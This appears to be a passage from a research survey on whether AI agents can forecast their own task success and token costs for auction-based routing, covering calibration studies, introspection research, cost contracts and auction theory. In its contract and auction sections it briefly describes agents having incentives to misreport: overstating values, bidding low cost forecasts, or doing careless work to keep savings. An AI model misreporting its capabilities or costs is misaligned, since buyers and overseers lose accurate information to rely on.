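The third experiment used 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per repair, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventual success. Again, all were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose quickly on the repairs they would complete but also rose slowly on the ones they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others, and some did worse.

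### Before, during and after a repair

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 harder repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The average repair changed 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and other copies of the same model estimated its chance of success.

The copy that made its forecast before the work began could read the report and search the code but couldn't run or change anything. Other copies read the record of the attempt when it was a quarter, half and three quarters complete. One reviewer judged whether the finished patch was correct, and another was instructed to look for bugs before judging it.

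| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
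| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

The study's best-known result, a predicted success rate of 77% against an actual 22%, comes from Gemini's reviews of finished patches. Gemini's forecasts before starting work matter more for an auction, and these were worse. They averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish one task from another.

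If each model had always stated its true average success rate, the Brier scores would have been 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, in the order of the table. All three models did considerably worse. A buyer who knew only their past success rates would have predicted their success more accurately than the models did.

Their ability to rank tasks is less certain. With only 100 repairs, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of forecasts made before the work is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. The forecasts may be useful, but they may also rank tasks little better than chance, which would give an AUROC of 0.50.

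All three models had a slightly lower AUROC when they judged the finished patch than when they made a forecast before the work, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes a reviewer overlook the difficulty of the task. In one case, a forecaster gave a repair a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer of the finished patch thought the logic looked sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

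In Li and colleagues' study of web research, by contrast, confidence became informative at the end. The kind of work may explain the difference. Kaddour and colleagues' choice of reviewers may also matter, because they were separate copies that had not done the work and couldn't run tests.

Claude's estimates of its chance of success fell during the work in 97% of its runs, and GPT's fell in 71%. The estimates fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the decline was of little use for deciding when to stop.

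Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model, though GPT's estimates fell almost equally for good and bad patches. Adjusting the estimates from ordinary reviews with a simple formula calibrated them far better than changing the instructions did, but such a formula can't make them better at distinguishing good patches from bad ones.

### Models from 2026

Later studies have found less extreme forecasts in some models, but overconfidence is still common. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two small models that can run on a personal computer. They used command-line tasks, such as configuring a server. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone, then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its true chances than a single attempt.

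On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

When agents overestimate their success by such large and unequal amounts, their forecasts can rank them in the wrong order. On the easier benchmark, Qwen solved 42% of the tasks and Tmax 55%, but adding each agent's overestimate to its success rate gives average forecasts of about 80% for Qwen and 77% for Tmax.

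Agents' forecasts can be much more informative on some tasks than on others. On one task, GLM-5.2 forecast a 96% chance of success and succeeded in 29 of its 32 attempts, while Qwen forecast 18% and succeeded once. An auction could easily have used these forecasts to choose between them. On another task, both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did. Since Qwen is cheaper to run, an auction that relied on these forecasts would have given it the task.

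*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, tested the newest models on 100 simulated household tasks. These ranged from waving a hand to finding and eating bread and then lying down. Before starting, each model listed the requirements it expected to meet and estimated the probability that its list would be exactly right. The models usually listed nearly every requirement, so this probability is close to a forecast of success, though not identical.

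The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the share of correct forecasts in each of ten probability bands, with more weight given to bands that contain more forecasts. For the last column, Yang and colleagues fitted a simple correction to each model's results on four fifths of the tasks and tested it on the rest.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration error | Error after correction |
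|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 35 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 34 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 26 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 34 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 49 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.81 | 55 | 13 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0.77 | 40 | 10 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model behind the mid-priced agent in the running example, had the largest calibration error but the second-best discrimination. Terra's raw forecasts were the best calibrated. After correction, Luna's forecasts are more useful than Terra's because the two models have about the same calibration error and Luna ranks its tasks better.

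These AUROCs are much higher than those for software repairs, but that is weak evidence of progress. Waving is obviously easier than a chore with several steps, whereas there are fewer such clues in a set of difficult repairs. Yang and colleagues also interfered with about half the runs, for example by making the simulated robot drop an object. An agent could hardly have foreseen this, so some of the apparent overconfidence may be bad luck.

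It is therefore hard to tell whether self-assessment is improving. The clearest sign of improvement comes from the Claude models that Barkan and colleagues tested on identical tasks, but the newest of those models dates from 2025. The 2026 results come from different tasks and prompts, so they can't show whether that trend continued. More capable models don't always forecast better, either. GLM-5.2 was better calibrated than the two small models, but Haiku had a smaller calibration error than the larger Sonnet. Some of the models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested were underconfident rather than overconfident.

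### How good a forecast could be

Even an agent that knew its exact chances would not reach an AUROC of 1, because its results vary from run to run. In the ten-task example, if the agent's true chances are 80% on half of its tasks and 40% on the other half, the informed forecasts are the best possible, yet their AUROC is only 0.71. A score of 0.64 on software repairs may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

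Even once work has begun, it is also hard to predict whether a particular attempt at a task will succeed. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared successful and failed attempts by coding agents at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, a trained predictor that read the record so far did no better than chance at telling them apart. This doesn't undermine bidding, which requires only the average chance of success on the task, but it limits how much any forecaster can improve on that average.

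Training can improve agents' forecasts of their own success. Hathidara rewarded Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, for accurate forecasts while it carried out text-based household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12, and its success rate did not fall. At the first step of a task, the trained agent could already recognize whether it was likely to fail that task, but it remained much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail.

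What a model learns from such training may not carry over to other subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, even on topics that the training had left out. But confidence tracked accuracy only on questions close to the training material. On more distant questions, it tracked how consistently the model would give the same answer, so confidence could be high on a question that the model always got wrong in the same way. An agent with this flaw would bid too aggressively on unfamiliar tasks where it makes the same mistake every time.

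## Whether an agent knows more about itself than an outsider does

Even an accurate forecast from an agent helps a buyer only if it improves on the prediction the buyer could make alone. Suppose the budget agent correctly states a 70% chance of success on ordinary bugs and a 23% chance on hard ones. A router with the agent's past results already has both numbers, so it would assign every bug the same way without the bid.

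### Measuring what a report adds

Let X be everything the buyer knows about the task and the agent, R the agent's report, and Y the outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The report's incremental information is the improvement in the buyer's best forecast when R joins X. Measured by the Brier score, it is

gain = E[(Y − P(Y = 1 | X))²] − E[(Y − P(Y = 1 | X, R))²].

The gain is zero if the report is unrelated to success among tasks that look the same to the buyer.

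Suppose an operator keeps notes on some parts of a library. The router can tell ordinary bugs from hard ones but can't see the notes. The four kinds of bug in the table are equally common.

| Agent's success rate | With notes | Without notes | Average, known to the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Hard bug | 65% | 15% | 40% |

The router forecasts 80% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, for an expected Brier score of 0.20. Suppose the agent can't judge difficulty, but forecasts 80% when it has notes and 40% when it doesn't. Its score is also 0.20. A buyer who combines the two forecasts can use the success rate for each of the four combinations of difficulty and notes, which lowers the score to about 0.16.

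If the agent overstated both of its forecasts by 15 points, its score would be 0.22, worse than the router's. But its report would still add just as much, because a buyer with past results could correct the error. An agent that judged difficulty perfectly but ignored its notes would add nothing.

The report's value in money depends on the other agents available. Say a repair is worth $10, an attempt costs $0.50, and another agent offers a surplus of $5 on any bug. The router alone would send the first agent only ordinary bugs, for an average surplus of $6.25. With the report, the buyer also gives the first agent the hard bugs for which it has notes, and the average rises to $6.50. If the other agent's surplus were below $1, the first agent would get every bug with or without the report, so the report would be worth nothing.

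Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, draw the same distinction for doctors. They studied decisions to admit emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors' decisions contained information that the score lacked. Similarly, only two of the six models in Fradkin and Krishnan's MarketBench forecast better than always guessing the average success rate, but a buyer might still have learned something from the forecasts of the other four.

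### What a buyer can predict alone

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built an outside predictor for coding agents. It estimates an ability θ for each model and each harness and a difficulty β for each task, then computes

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_harness − β_task),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a new task, the predictor estimates the difficulty from features such as the problem statement and the state of the code.

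*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ge and colleagues' predictor had an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 0.786 with the problem statement alone. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer, because the full version also reads the reference solution. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 0.62 and 0.64 that GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved when forecasting their own repairs. Those repairs were on a different benchmark, and Ge and colleagues' figures cover many agents at once, which makes prediction easier because some agents are much stronger than others.

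The formula includes the ability and difficulty from Fradkin and Krishnan's model but not the random draw for fit, so it ranks tasks in the same order for every agent. A bid improves the prediction only if it contains information about that draw. A high AUROC doesn't show that a bid contains such information, because a predictor can score well just by recognizing which tasks are hard, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues warn.

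### Introspection and position

An agent could learn about its fit for a task in two ways. One is introspection, a model's access to its own internal state, such as a signal that it remembers how a library handles leap years. The other is position, which may include a private document collection, special tools, a memory of earlier work, logs of past results or a free machine. A short program may be enough to assess position, since it can check whether a file appears in the logs or how many jobs are waiting.

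*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) describes a system that divides a large collection of data files among helper agents. The helpers differ mainly in which files they are given, and each decides for itself whether it can answer a posted request. But the system's designers create this division by having a language model sort the files by name, so they could also give a central router an index of the files.

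Information is harder to centralize when it has separate owners. In *ZeroRAG* (2026), documents stay with the peers that own them, and queries pass from peer to peer without a central index. The system found 93.0% of the relevant documents, compared with 97.3% for a central index. Since the central index does slightly better, the case for leaving information where it is depends on owners being unwilling to share it.

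Outsiders could also use whatever a model learns about itself by introspection. If Claude Opus 5.5 could estimate its chance of fixing a bug this way, any buyer with access to the model could ask it for a forecast and pass the answer to a router, without holding an auction.

### Models predicting themselves and each other

Under the standard set out in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model shows special access to itself only if it predicts itself better than another model with the same external information does. Binder and colleagues had earlier reported such an advantage in models trained to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a rival explanation, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. If that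 is right, a closely related model could predict an agent almost as well as the agent could predict itself.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested predictions of success directly. They trained models on records of which exam questions a target model had answered correctly, then had them predict whether the target would get new questions right. In the version closest to bidding, the predictor saw only the question and the target's name. The table shows the AUROCs for two large models.

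| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models. The two self-predictions average 0.755 and the two cross-predictions 0.743, a difference of about 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.01 or less for two pairs of smaller models. With only about 3,500 test questions, differences this small could easily be luck.

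Records of other models helped more than self-prediction. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the results of eight models. Its predictions were about 2 percentage points more accurate than those of predictors trained on one target each. This held whether or not the predictors could see the answers. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's own results better than a copy trained only on those results. A buyer who deals with many agents can collect such records, while each agent may have only its own. The predictor did less well on a different set of questions, where it needed a small sample of new results to become well calibrated.

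### Questions on which models disagree

These averages could hide some self-knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had the same outcome on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so anything that predicts Gemma's success usually predicts Llama's too.

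Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a question. One probe predicted whether the target model would succeed from the target's own activations, and others predicted it from another model's activations on the same question. Across all questions, using the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

They then scored the same probes only on questions that just one of the two models had answered correctly. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a retrained probe could have succeeded by predicting the other model's result and reversing it. These questions also matter most for choosing an agent, because when both agents would succeed or both would fail, the choice affects only the cost.

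On factual questions, the target's own activations now had the advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they had none on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared partway through the network and grew in deeper layers, which fits the idea that it comes from memory retrieval. Models differ in which facts they have stored, whereas any capable reader may be able to tell how hard a mathematical problem is.

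The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. Even at the most informative layer, the published figures imply AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 for the target's own activations on these questions. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, showed a similar pattern. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding, which needs both memory of particular libraries and reasoning, so software repair could resemble either case.

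An operator that hosts a model can also feed a signal from the model's activations straight into its router, without relying on a bid. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to estimate a model's chance of success on mathematics and coding problems before it wrote anything, and proposed them as a guide for routing. Only the vendor can read the activations of a closed commercial model, so for everyone else the signal remains private information.

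### Newer tests of what models can report

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, lying and rule-breaking. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behavior. The correlation was about the same, at 0.28, when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" rather than themselves. When models saw their own past results instead of the test questions, the correlation was 0.19, while a different model reading those results achieved 0.28.

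They also measured how well a model's predictions matched its own behavior after accounting for the average behavior of the other models, which is what matters for bidding. When the model predicted from the exact questions, the remaining correlation was 0.12. Part of this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. Three frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear improvement over smaller ones.

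In the only one of the nine evaluations that concerned ability, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4% of the predictable variation was specific to a model, because models largely did worse on the same subjects. The other models' results predicted a model's performance with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.43 for its own forecasts. This leaves little for a bare model to add, although differences between individual tasks may be larger than differences between whole subjects.

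Other results support this. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other's behavior as accurately as their own. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own activations, and found that classifiers given only the input performed equally well. They also argue that true introspection requires a model to represent its own states as such. A buyer needs only a useful private signal, however the model produces it.

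Other evidence suggests that models do know things about themselves that outsiders don't. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behavior, though the extent varies by task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behavior more than explanations written by different models did. The models gave those explanations after answering, however, so the result may not apply to bids, which agents must make before doing the work.

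*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that is closer to bidding. Before attempting competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b forecast its own success with an AUROC of 0.859. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B predicted gpt-oss's success with AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.768, about as well as the problems' difficulty ratings alone. A forecast used about 340 tokens, compared with 18,200 for an attempt, so gpt-oss was probably not solving the problems first.

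The comparison still doesn't establish self-knowledge. Only 78% of gpt-oss's forecasts were usable, while the outsiders gave a forecast for every problem. The outsiders may also have been weaker judges of mathematics in general. A fairer test would include an equally strong outsider and check whether gpt-oss predicts other models as well as it predicts itself.

### Where this leaves the case for bidding

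These results strengthen the case for a central router when one operator runs a set of bare models. A model may know a little more about itself than an outsider does, especially about what it remembers, but the operator can get that information without an auction.

But when agents have separate owners, an agent's own notes, tools and logs would give it an advantage over an outsider. Tests of introspection deliberately exclude these by giving the insider and the outsider the same external information, so their negative results don't show how large that advantage is.

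Alur and colleagues offer a way to test whether an agent's forecasts contain information that the buyer's router lacks. The buyer collects pairs of tasks that look alike to the router, with the agent's forecast and the eventual result for each task. It then randomly swaps the two forecasts within some of the pairs, recalculates the total error, and repeats this many times. If the forecasts contain nothing beyond what the router knows, swapping them should make no systematic difference. If only 9 of 999 swapped versions have an error at least as low as the original, the chance of such a result without private information is about 1%. The pairs must be closely matched, or the buyer may mistake a visible difference between tasks for private knowledge.

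The buyer could separate introspection from position by comparing three predictions on new tasks: its router's alone, the router's with a forecast from a bare copy of the agent's model, and the router's with the real agent's forecast. If the bare copy's forecast improved the prediction, that would be evidence of introspection, or at least of a better reading of the task. Any further improvement from the real agent's forecast would come from the agent's position. The agents would need separate owners and real private data, and the router would need every record a buyer could ordinarily obtain. The experiment should also measure how often the better predictions change which agent gets the work, and how much surplus that adds.

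## Forecasting cost, and paying for a better estimate

Agents have to forecast their costs as well as their chances of success. In the score Vp − c, a cost error of $1 changes the score as much as a probability error of 1/V, which is 10 percentage points on a $10 repair. Cost errors hardly matter for the budget agent, whose whole cost is $0.25, but they matter for the premium agent. If it forecast $1.50 instead of $3.00 for the ordinary bug, its score would rise from $6.50 to $8.00, and it would beat the mid-priced agent, which should win with $7.80.

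### Why the same repair costs different amounts

After each command, a coding agent's harness resends the whole conversation to the model, including every earlier result. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file and then makes 20 more calls to the model, the file adds 100,000 input tokens to the total. A detour early in a run therefore makes every later step more expensive. Vendors charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this repeated text was still the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bill.

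In the study, eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted each of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified four times. On average, a model's most expensive run of a repair cost about twice as much as its cheapest. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. Human difficulty ratings were a weak guide to token use. Of the repairs rated at more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average repair rated at under 15 minutes.

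The extra spending achieved little. Accuracy rose slightly from a model's cheapest run to its second cheapest and then leveled off, and the expensive runs often reopened and re-edited the same files. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 repairs that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. An agent that overestimates its chances of success will therefore probably underestimate its costs too.

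### Forecasts by agents and by an outside program

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to forecast its own token use. The agent could search the repository and run commands, but had to give an estimate instead of attempting the repair. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. All eight models systematically underestimated their use, especially of input tokens, for which forecasts stayed small even when actual use reached millions.

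A bidder can guess too low by forecasting the cost of a typical run instead of the average cost. If the mid-priced agent spends $0.30 on nine runs out of ten and $2.30 on the tenth, a typical run costs $0.30 but the average is $0.50. This can't fully explain the errors, though, because most of the models' forecasts were too low, and a forecast of the typical run would be too high about as often as too low.

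In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared agents' forecasts with those of a small trained program, also called TokenCast. They recorded 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks, including software repairs, search questions and questions about long documents. Before a run starts, the program forecasts mainly from the task description and what it has learned from past runs. It updates its forecast after every call, using evidence such as the length of the conversation and the number of failed steps.

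The table shows the average error, in thousands of tokens, of forecasts made before a software repair starts. The first column gives the error from always predicting the model's median token use on past tasks.

| Model | Past median | Agent's own forecast | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 |
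| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 |

These errors are large, given that GPT-5.4's median run used about 245,000 tokens in one harness and 315,000 in the other. But the agents' errors were 12% to 22% smaller than those from using the past median as the forecast, so their forecasts contained some information about the particular task. TokenCast did about as well without inspecting the code, with a smaller error than the agents for three models and a larger one for the other three.

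Across all the benchmarks and models, TokenCast's error after each completed call was on average 27.8% lower than that of the best competing method. Before work began, its error was 2.2% higher than the best competing method's.

The agents were also too sure of their forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for ranges that would contain the total with 90% probability, but the ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide and contained the total 82% of the time.

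Forecasting itself takes compute, and the amount varies widely. In Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens to forecast a repair as to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 32%, and two older Sonnet models used more than 200%. If ten bidders each used 32%, choosing one of them would take more than three times as many tokens as the repair. TokenCast takes 2.1 milliseconds for its initial forecast and 32.8 milliseconds for all its updates during an average repair.

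But TokenCast needs records of similar work. On unfamiliar types of task, its forecasts during a run had errors 31% to 47% larger than the agents' own. After it learned from 20 tasks of the new type, its errors were 15% to 18% smaller than theirs. An agent's own cost forecast is therefore most useful to a buyer who has no such records.

### Who pays for an overrun

A contract determines who bears the cost of a bad forecast. The table compares four versions.

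| Contract | Who pays for an overrun | Who needs a cost forecast | Agent's incentive to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Agent | Agent, to set its price | Strong |
| Payment per token | Buyer | Buyer, to compare agents | None, or negative if tokens carry a margin |
| Capped budget, work stops at the cap | Buyer, up to the cap | Both, to judge whether the cap is enough | Weak |
| Capped budget, agent must finish | Buyer up to the cap, agent beyond it | Both, to agree on the cap | Weak below the cap, strong above it |

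At a fixed price of $0.60, the mid-priced agent gains $0.30 on each of nine runs and loses $1.70 on the tenth, which costs it $2.30, for an average profit of $0.10 per run. If it forecast only the typical cost and accepted $0.40, it would lose an average of $0.10 per run.

Under a fixed price, the agent keeps whatever it saves, even if it saves by doing careless work. Paying only for success discourages carelessness, but a low price can then make the agent give up too early. Suppose a successful repair is worth $10, the agent would receive $1 for it, and after a bad start the agent must spend another $2 for an 80% chance of success. Finishing would add $8 − $2 = $6 to welfare, but the agent stops because its expected payment is only $0.80. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, success is worth the full $10 to the agent, so it would continue.

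Payment per token protects the agent from the cost of overruns and gives it little reason to avoid them. With a 20% margin, it earns $0.06 on a cheap run and $0.46 on the expensive one. A low forecast also helps it win the job, and it is still paid for every token it uses unless the contract makes the forecast binding.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that customers dislike paying for failures and not knowing the bill in advance. They still expect payment by consumption to remain the most practical arrangement until forecasts improve, because individual runs are so unpredictable. This unpredictability is a weaker objection to fixed prices when an operator handles many jobs. The total cost of 100 repairs like the ones above would average $50, with a standard deviation of only $6, if the overruns were independent. But volume doesn't protect an operator whose forecasts are too low on average,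 as the measured forecasts were.

A cap limits the buyer's loss but may cut off work worth finishing. A $1 cap would save $1.30 on the expensive run but lose the chance of a repair worth $10, so it saves money on balance only if such a run would succeed less than 13% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that expensive runs were no more accurate than moderately priced ones, but this doesn't mean that expensive runs nearly always fail.

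Forecasts made during a run may allow a more selective limit on tokens than a fixed budget. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded repairs by GPT-5.4 and used TokenCast's forecasts to decide when to stop them. This saved an average of 21.3% of tokens compared with fixed budgets, while the same share of runs reached their recorded end. They did not measure whether the repairs worked, so the saving in tokens per successful repair is unknown.

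### Bidding a schedule instead of one number

An agent's chance of success depends partly on how much it is allowed to spend. It could bid a schedule listing its probability of success at several budgets, instead of a single probability and cost. The next table shows invented schedules for two agents, assuming each spends its whole budget.

| Budget | Mid-priced p | Surplus, V = $10 | Surplus, V = $30 | Premium p | Surplus, V = $10 | Surplus, V = $30 |
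|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.60 | $5.50 | $17.50 | 0.10 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| $1 | 0.75 | $6.50 | $21.50 | 0.35 | $2.50 | $9.50 |
| $2 | 0.80 | $6.00 | $22.00 | 0.75 | $5.50 | $20.50 |
| $4 | 0.82 | $4.20 | $20.60 | 0.95 | $5.50 | $24.50 |

Given the same two schedules, a buyer who values the repair at $10 should give the mid-priced agent $1, and a buyer who values it at $30 should give the premium agent $4.

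If the buyer announces V, however, each agent can work out its own best budget and bid for that budget alone, so the full schedule adds nothing. The schedule is more useful when the buyer wants to keep V private or has to divide a limited budget among many tasks. Porter and colleagues' rule would still reward honesty. The winner keeps any surplus above the runner-up's score, so it gains most when the buyer chooses the budget with the highest true surplus.

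The main difficulty is that the agent must forecast its chances of success at several budgets, and the buyer can test only the forecast for the budget it chooses. Agents that can't give a reliable range for their token use may also struggle to predict how their chances of success change with the budget.

In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm (2004) used a similar schedule, called a performance profile, to describe how a program's results depend on the computing it receives. In their model, the bidder uses the profile to decide how much work to put into preparing its bid.

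### Bidders who must compute their own values

Their main example is a delivery company that wants to bid for an additional delivery. To find out what the delivery would cost, the company has to plan its truck routes with and without it, and both are hard computing problems. More computing may find better routes, which would make the delivery cheaper. In other cases, such as investigating whether a painting is a forgery, the work only makes an estimate more accurate. Better accuracy doesn't raise the painting's expected value, so it is worth paying for only if it might change the bid.

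A bidder may also want to investigate its rivals. Suppose two agents compete under the second-price rule for the right to do a task. The task is worth either $10 or $4 to agent 1, which can find out which at almost no cost. It is worth either $8 or nothing to agent 2, which must spend $0.60 to find out. Each agent's two values are equally likely, and agent 2 can discover agent 1's value for $0.10.

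If agent 2 investigates only its own value, it makes a $4 profit a quarter of the time, so its average profit is $0.40 after the $0.60 cost of investigating. It does better by first investigating agent 1's value, which costs $0.10. If that value is $10, agent 2 can't win profitably and doesn't spend the $0.60. If it is $4, agent 2 investigates its own value and expects $2.00 − $0.60 = $1.40. Its average profit is then 0.5 × $1.40 − $0.10 = $0.60. Larson and Sandholm call investigating a competitor's value strategic deliberation.

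Spending the $0.10 is wasteful because agent 1 already knows its own value. The auctioneer could ask agent 1 and pass on the answer, but agent 1 would then have a reason to claim $10 even when its value is $4. Agent 2 would drop out without investigating, and agent 1 would win without competition.

Larson and Sandholm (2005), in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, turned this conflict into an impossibility theorem. They wanted an auction with three properties:

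- The auctioneer takes no part in working out the bidders' values.
- No bidder gains by investigating another bidder's value.
- No bidder gains by acting as if it had a value that it could not really have.

Larson and Sandholm proved that no auction in which the bidders' actions affect the outcome can have all three properties for every possible set of bidders. This condition excludes auctions that ignore the bids and choose a winner at random, which can have all three. They would keep the third property and relax one of the others. For example, the auctioneer could learn how much effort each bidder's investigation takes and tell the bidders when to investigate, but it would then be doing some of the work of a central router.

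Strategic deliberation is realistic for AI agents, because a bidder can get a forecast from a rival's model if that model is public, even without seeing the rival's private notes and tools.

Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, studied what is possible when bidders can investigate only their own values. Even then, the second-price rule no longer gives each bidder a strategy that is best whatever the others do. *DS Auction Design for Deliberative Agents* (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2011) gives a two-bidder example. A bidder that pays c to learn its value earns 1 − c, whatever its rival does. A bidder that doesn't pay earns 1 if its rival pays and 0 if neither does, so whether it should pay depends on what its rival does.

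A sequence of posted prices avoids this problem. The seller offers the item to one bidder at a fixed price, and moves to another if the first declines. Each bidder needs to compare only the price, the item's likely value to it and the cost of learning more. Thompson and Leyton-Brown proved that such auctions always have dominant strategies when the bidders' values are independent, and that in some settings any auction with dominant strategies gives results that a sequence of posted prices can also give. However, an early bidder may accept the task even though a later one would have done it better.

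### When a better estimate is worth its price

*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the posted-price idea to AI models. In its version, called Pandora's Bidder, an agent can buy a task at price p. The agent has an initial estimate of the task's value to it and can pay c for a better one. Before paying, it expects the better estimate G to follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

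Without the better estimate, the agent buys the task if μ is above p, for an expected profit of max(μ − p, 0). With it, the agent buys only if G turns out to be above p. The value of the information is the difference:

VoI(p) = E[max(G − p, 0)] − max(μ − p, 0).

For a normal distribution, the first term is (μ − p)Φ(α) + σφ(α), where α = (μ − p)/σ, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value.

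A better estimate is most valuable when the price equals the estimated mean, because the decision could then go either way. In that case the formula reduces to σφ(0), or about 0.399σ. If a successful result is worth 1 and σ is 0.2, the agent should pay up to about 0.08 for the better estimate. On a $10 repair, that is 80 cents, more than the mid-priced agent spends on a whole attempt. If the price is 0.2 above or below the mean, the value of the better estimate falls to about 0.017, because it is much less likely to change the decision.

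Suppose μ is 0.6, σ is 0.2 and a check costs 0.03. Checking is worthwhile at prices between about 0.47 and 0.73. The agent should accept without checking at lower prices and decline at higher ones.

Pandora's Router, a central version, uses the same calculation. It is named after a classic search problem in which Pandora pays to open boxes with unknown contents. Here the boxes are models, and the upper end of the range, 0.73, is the model's reservation price. The router checks the model with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best result so far exceeds every remaining reservation price. It can also choose a model without checking it. Since a task may be hard for every model, the router revises its remaining estimates after each check.

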